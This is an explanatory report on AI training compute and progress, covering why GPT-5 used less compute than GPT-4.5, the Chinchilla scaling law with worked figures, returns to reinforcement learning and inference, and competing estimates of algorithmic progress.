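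Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Such a run would have used about half of the company's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible". He expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027. GPT-6 may have come close to 10^27 FLOP a little before then, although its total includes reinforcement learning.

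### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each numbered GPT model on roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. It was probably trained on less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The main reason was that reinforcement learning had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all the later stages. Around September 2024, they found methods that made the later stages far more productive, so tripling the compute there helped at least as much as tripling it in pretraining. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling the later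 stages costs only another $4 million.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In the example, a $22 million model would match a $202 million one. These amounts are only illustrative, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost nearly as much as Grok 4.

Data from Anthropic show how much reinforcement learning could add to a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, so its pretraining had worked better. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had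 about the same loss, yet o1 scored 15 points higher.

GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its training compute predicted, although it disappointed many people and some took it as a sign that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. The prediction comes from tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, which used Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve. The larger run had worked, but OpenAI could get more for its money elsewhere.

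Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and get the benefits of both. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, and each experiment is slower and more expensive with a larger model. It also needs good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

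GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably used more. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same level as pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then be expensive too. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction was correct if Brockman's figure for GPT-6 is right and the run lasted about three months. But McCandlish's statement shows that another leading developer was still advancing the frontier with much smaller runs more than a year after GPT-5.

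### How to use the trend in a forecast

The trend describes the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 56 in two and a half years. Yet over the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2025). Grok 4 took far more compute, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Using the trend to predict the compute behind the best model of 2025 would have overestimated it by a factor of ten or more.

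Developers can go through a period of small training runs without having reached a limit. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation could do 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. Data centres have kept growing while many runs stayed small, so the largest run could grow tenfold in a single generation of models.

A training run's compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. The smaller model's training run could count as small or very large depending on the answer.

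The trend is still a reasonable starting point for predicting the largest runs several years ahead, but the predictions depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold and fivefold growth a year give predictions that differ by a factor of four for September 2026 and nearly seven for the end of 2028.

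## Why does more compute make models more capable?

A developer can spend compute on pretraining a larger model on more text, on giving a model more practice through reinforcement learning, or on letting a finished model work longer on each answer. All three improve performance, but the returns diminish because each further gain takes a multiple of the compute already used.

### The scaling law for pretraining

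Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, while at 10% the loss would be 2.30.

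In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that performance improves predictably as models grow. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens of text.

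In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The researchers trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that when compute grows tenfold, model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

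The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team measured short runs. Developers normally make smaller and smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its runs and read off results partway through, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Many of its models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

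*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited training text. Since compute is about 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed compute budget can shrink one of these two terms only by letting the other grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly depends on the budget, because α and β are nearly equal. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

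The constants first published with the formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper, fitted the formula again and got a ratio of about 20:

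*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose that a developer spends 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated total for Grok 4, entirely on pretraining. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*², so

*N* = √(5×10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 2×10^12.

The model would have about 2 trillion parameters and learn from about 40 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives its loss, and that of a model with a tenth of the compute:

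| | 5×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.65 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Training tokens | 13 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Total loss | 1.888 | 1.864 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.024, or 1.3%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token rises from 15.1% to 15.5%. With Hoffmann's original constants, the loss falls by 1.9%. The improvement looks small mainly because most of the loss is unavoidable. The avoidable part falls by a third, from 0.071 to 0.047.

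These figures show the general shape of the returns but are not reliable predictions for a modern model. When Hoffmann's team compared models at fixed budgets, the largest budget was 3×10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict the loss of larger runs from smaller ones and found that the errors grew with the gap in compute. Training text and model designs have also changed since 2022.

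Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. Training a smaller model on more tokens can be worth the slightly higher loss because the model then needs less compute for inference. According to the formula, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens is more than a third smaller than a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss is only about 0.001 higher.

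### How a small fall in loss becomes a large gain

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are poor tests of a model's ability. Some are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and others are nearly impossible, such as a stranger's name. Only a few test whether the model has followed an argument or done a calculation correctly.

Suppose that one token in a hundred is a decisive step of this kind, and that a better model gets such steps right 99% of the time instead of 90%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by

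0.01 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.001.

An increase in a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% would be hard to notice on a graph, but it raises the chance of completing a 50-step task without an error from 0.5% (0.90^50) to 61% (0.99^50). Real tasks are less strict, since a model can often notice and correct a mistake. Wiblin gives much the same explanation in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* for why programmers suddenly found AI agents useful at the end of 2025. The chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it themselves.

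Earlier GPT models also made large gains on tasks. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. The formula gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.90 for a well-proportioned model with GPT-4's compute. That is only about 5% lower, yet the share of wrong answers on MMLU fell by three-quarters. Better data and later training stages probably also contributed to GPT-4's score.

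The scaling law predicts only a model's average loss, not which tasks the model will learn. The same fall in loss could come from knowing more rare names or from making fewer errors in algebra. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). These losses are lower than those above because OpenAI measures them on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objected that nobody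 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, more compute lets the model make more or longer attempts at its training tasks, and the training process adjusts it more often. Researchers usually measure the result as the share of tasks the model solves. This share can't exceed 100%, so it eventually levels off as compute grows.

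Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large systematic study of these curves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers a program could check. In each round the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

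*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches as compute *C* grows without limit. At *C*_mid the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, for example, the model has made 90% of the gain at 9 times *C*_mid and 99% at 99 times *C*_mid.

In their main test, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and used it to predict the second half. The measured success rates closely followed the prediction. They also found that some training methods have higher ceilings than others, so a method that leads at first can fall behind with more compute. One small change, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It reduced slight differences between the probabilities calculated by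 the software that generated the model's attempts and those calculated by the software that adjusted the model. Many other popular changes only helped the model reach about the same ceiling sooner.

A developer can therefore use small runs to choose a method for a larger one, as in pretraining. But the test covered only a doubling of compute, and 100,000 hours on these chips is about a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. Later studies have similar limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-curve and a simpler formula, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, both fitted its data almost perfectly. Both formulas gave reliable predictions for maths up to twice the compute in the fitted data, but less reliable predictions for programming and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) couldn't locate the ceiling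 with the compute available. Forecasters have no published curve for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute.

For frontier models, the evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's not until late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same single boost from reinforcement learning.

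The gains may also be narrower than they appear from the index. Epoch AI checked a fourth measure, based on an unusual programming benchmark called WeirdML, and found no acceleration. It explains that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

### Letting a model compute longer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more arithmetic before answering, check its work, or try another approach. Developers can therefore improve a trained model's results by letting it write more.

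When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, at different amounts of inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reads from the chart that 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or nine percentage points for each doubling. He found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. This steady gain per doubling is probably the middle of an S-curve. On some benchmarks the score levels off below 80%, however long the model works.

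Reinforcement learning improves models partly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers. In one case that Ord examined, training made the model somewhat better at answers of the same length, but most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long. So when a benchmark score rises after reinforcement learning, part of the gain requires extra compute each time someone uses the model.

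### Are these gains too expensive?

In October 2025, Ord argued that these two ways of using compute would soon become too expensive to keep AI progress on its existing course. OpenAI's second chart for o1 showed its AIME score rising from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement learning compute increased 100-fold, half the slope of the inference chart. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much for inference. A later chart fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold from o1 to o3.

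Ord then compared both with pretraining, where one GPT generation corresponds to 100 times as much compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a developer would need about 1,000 times as much inference compute to get the same benefit. By Ord's rule, it would need about a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute only because they began with so little of it. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading developers were close to this point, and that xAI had perhaps reached it with Grok 4. After that, he argued, developers would depend mostly on longer answers, which require more compute each time a model is used.

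Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes come from a few data points. Methods have probably improved since then. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 and o3. Ord's factor of a million is weaker still, because it combines this slope with rough estimates for inference. His point about the rising cost of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on either factor.

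Epoch AI also objects that the cost of inference doesn't stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do as well. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. The fall could slow down, because very small models may never become good agents, and benchmarks may overstate how capable the cheaper models are.

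This answers Ord only in part. Falling costs determine how soon a capability becomes cheap enough for wide use. They matter less for forecasting when the most capable systems will first exist, since a developer could pay the initial price for work as valuable as AI research. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that rising inference costs explain most of the recent gains.

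### Did pretraining stop paying?

Ord's argument began from a common view in 2024 and 2025 that larger pretraining runs no longer helped much. He wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining compute had "stalled out". GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and AI agents were still too unreliable for most work in October 2025.

Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published a year later show that pretraining had indeed contributed little in those years. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, hardly better than GPT-4's 0.91, though their capabilities differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 140 (极客慢生活, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no progress in pretraining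 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 shows that larger training runs still worked. The other models' losses stayed level mostly because companies had turned to reinforcement learning, and some were struggling to carry out larger runs.

In 2026, companies returned to larger models, and pretraining improved again. Wiblin reports rumours that Claude Mythos has perhaps five times as many parameters as earlier Claude Opus models. On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos represented about six months' progress in three months. Its successor two months later improved at the earlier rate. This pattern fits a one-off gain from a larger model, although Wiblin warns that there are only two data points.

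OpenAI's pretraining losses show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Ord suspects an error in the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster rate is partly catch-up and may not continue.

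The broader capability indices didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could hide some of the improvement in pretraining. For now, forecasters can't assume that a fall in loss will bring an equal gain on tasks.

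More compute can't explain the whole fall in OpenAI's losses either. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. The later fall, from 0.876 to 0.76, is more than three times as large. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by another 0.034, that later fall would have taken more than a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute, or over 2×10^29 FLOP. That is at least 40 times what all of Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. The test uses OpenAI's own code, so part of the fall may come from training on more code, which would help less on other tests. Much of the rest must have come from better methods and data. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and data.

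## How much of AI progress comes from compute?

Growth in training compute accounts for about a quarter to two-thirds of recent AI progress, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The division between compute and algorithms is partly artificial, because some of the most important new methods help much more when a developer has more compute.

### Effective compute

If better methods and data let a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic progress has been threefold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic progress since a chosen date. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP with this year's methods counts as 3×10^26 FLOP of effective compute, because last year's methods would have needed that much to train an equally capable model.

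Capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so the two sources of progress can be compared by the logarithms of their growth rates. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the split is:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 67% |
| 3× | 12× | 56% |
| 10× | 40× | 38% |
| 50× | 200× | 26% |

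### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match it, and finds that compute efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

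Estimates of how much AI progress comes from compute depend heavily on the performance level used to compare models. If the target is easy, early models could reach it with only a little more compute than later ones, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. Algorithms seem to have contributed far more if the target is hard, because early models might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach it. In image recognition, the choice of target can change the estimate about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

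Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text. They then changed the scaling law so that each parameter and each token counts for more as time passes:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*e^(*aT*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*bT*))^β

Here *T* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which developers learn to make better use of parameters and data. Since compute is about 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b* even if physical compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The widely used figure of threefold a year comes from this estimate. They also found that growth in physical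 compute had contributed more than algorithms.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that methods differ, and that developers choose the size of a run knowing how good their methods are. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data, data will seem to help less than it does, and the formula will overestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula will underestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%.

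The 2024 estimate may be too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β (the exponent for data) of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Whitfill's first rough correction divides the rate of progress by nine, which would reduce a threefold gain a year to about 13% a year. But the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and Whitfill doesn't treat the correction as a new estimate.

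### Why newer estimates are higher

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. They used an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The researchers estimated *k* by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Across three generations of Llama, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weakness is that this estimate depends heavily on *k*. The values from the first two generations imply four- or fivefold progress a year, while the value from the third implies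 twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) takes several capability levels and, for each, fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but the results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

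Catching up differs from advancing the frontier because developers who follow know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A high catch-up rate therefore shows how quickly a capability spreads, but not how far the best models would improve if their developers' compute stopped growing.

Other recent estimates are closer to the old one. *The Price of Progress* estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running openly available models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho, who led both studies above, now guesses about tenfold once reinforcement learning and other later training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. There is too little public data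 on the compute used in those later stages to estimate their contribution properly.

### Methods that help only at large scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. They removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

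Most of the missing gain may come from one change. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time. Transformers, which process many tokens at once, replaced them. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, but 29 times as much for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

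| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The first two gains grow with scale. Comparing each year's larger models with an LSTM would therefore show efficiency rising every year, even if nobody had invented anything since the Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing advantage of one method for a steady flow of new ones. The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary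 Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two simple formulas to show why scale dependence matters for forecasts. The usual assumption is that capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute, so doubling either one has the same effect. In an extreme version of scale dependence, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *A* and *T* are both 100, raising *A* to 1,000 does not increase capability until the developer gets more compute.

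The evidence for scale dependence is only suggestive. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the curve about 100,000-fold beyond the data. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. And researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for other methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

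### Progress that compute pays for

Developers also need compute to discover better methods. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore have to run experiments with larger models to find out which ideas work. Some ideas may also be useful only once models are large enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore a result of having more chips.

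Better data also counts as algorithmic progress, and may be the larger part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving to the 2025 methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

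Because the gains overlapped, together they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying them. This is well below the estimates for frontier models, but Patel and Han expect some methods to matter more at larger scale. Much of the work on model design went into preventing large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments barely measure. Careful selection of text, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

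Developers have also shifted their training data from ordinary web pages to text and exercises written to teach the skills they want. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but no benchmark tests that knowledge. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from a change in what models are good at.

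### Did progress speed up?

If AI capabilities have improved faster without faster growth in compute, something else must explain the acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML.

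Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked the curve's forecast for the next six months, then added the next model and repeated.

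Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines predicted them best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. In the lines that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI in September 2026, the jump was almost five points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Several of the upward curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so the study shows that progress sped up but not whether it is still accelerating.

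WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted it best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speed-up concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up.

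### Does compute matter less than people thought?

In the *Rosetta Stone* data, capability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. If training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, a rough estimate of its contribution is 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.23 units a year. That is about two-thirds of progress before April 2024 and one-third after. Using the values of *k* from the separate Llama generations in place of 0.168, compute's share was 47–79% before and 24–40% after.

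Developers found a way to improve models faster without making their training runs grow faster, which supports the view that capability depends less on compute than people thought. But this comparison counts only the compute used in final training runs. OpenAI's total research compute more than doubled in 2025, and reasoning models also use more compute for each answer.

A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning gave a one-off gain, because scaling it up took little extra compute only while it used a small share of training compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once that share was no longer small.

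At its early growth rate, compute for reinforcement learning would have caught up with pretraining compute in 2025. Yet two years after the first reasoning models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still following the same trend line. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports an ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The line fitted to models up to June predicts almost exactly that score.

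The objection could still be right despite the steady trend, because companies went back to larger pretraining runs in 2026, and the extra compute may have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. The acceleration is good evidence that progress can diverge from the growth of training compute for a year or two, but much weaker evidence that progress would continue at this rate if compute stopped growing.

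### What developers with fewer chips can do

If compute were decisive, developers with far fewer chips should fall steadily further behind. Chinese developers are the obvious test. In 2025, Z.ai was spending only about a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI. Epoch AI's scores show how long after the frontier some of the best Chinese models reached the same level:

| Model | Release | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag |
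|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |

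The scores are uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress, so small differences in the lag are not reliable. But the lag is short and has not clearly grown since late 2025.

Some of these developers' models also took little compute to train. A commenter on Scher's post cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. That is less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4, released in July, yet DeepSeek's model scored nearly as high on the ECI (145.0, compared with 146.9 for Grok 4). It is also about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which scored 126.2, so the improvement over GPT-4 can't have come from a larger training run.

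Some of a model's capability may come from other companies' training runs through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The usual FLOP estimate for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, even though distillation depends on it. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond it.

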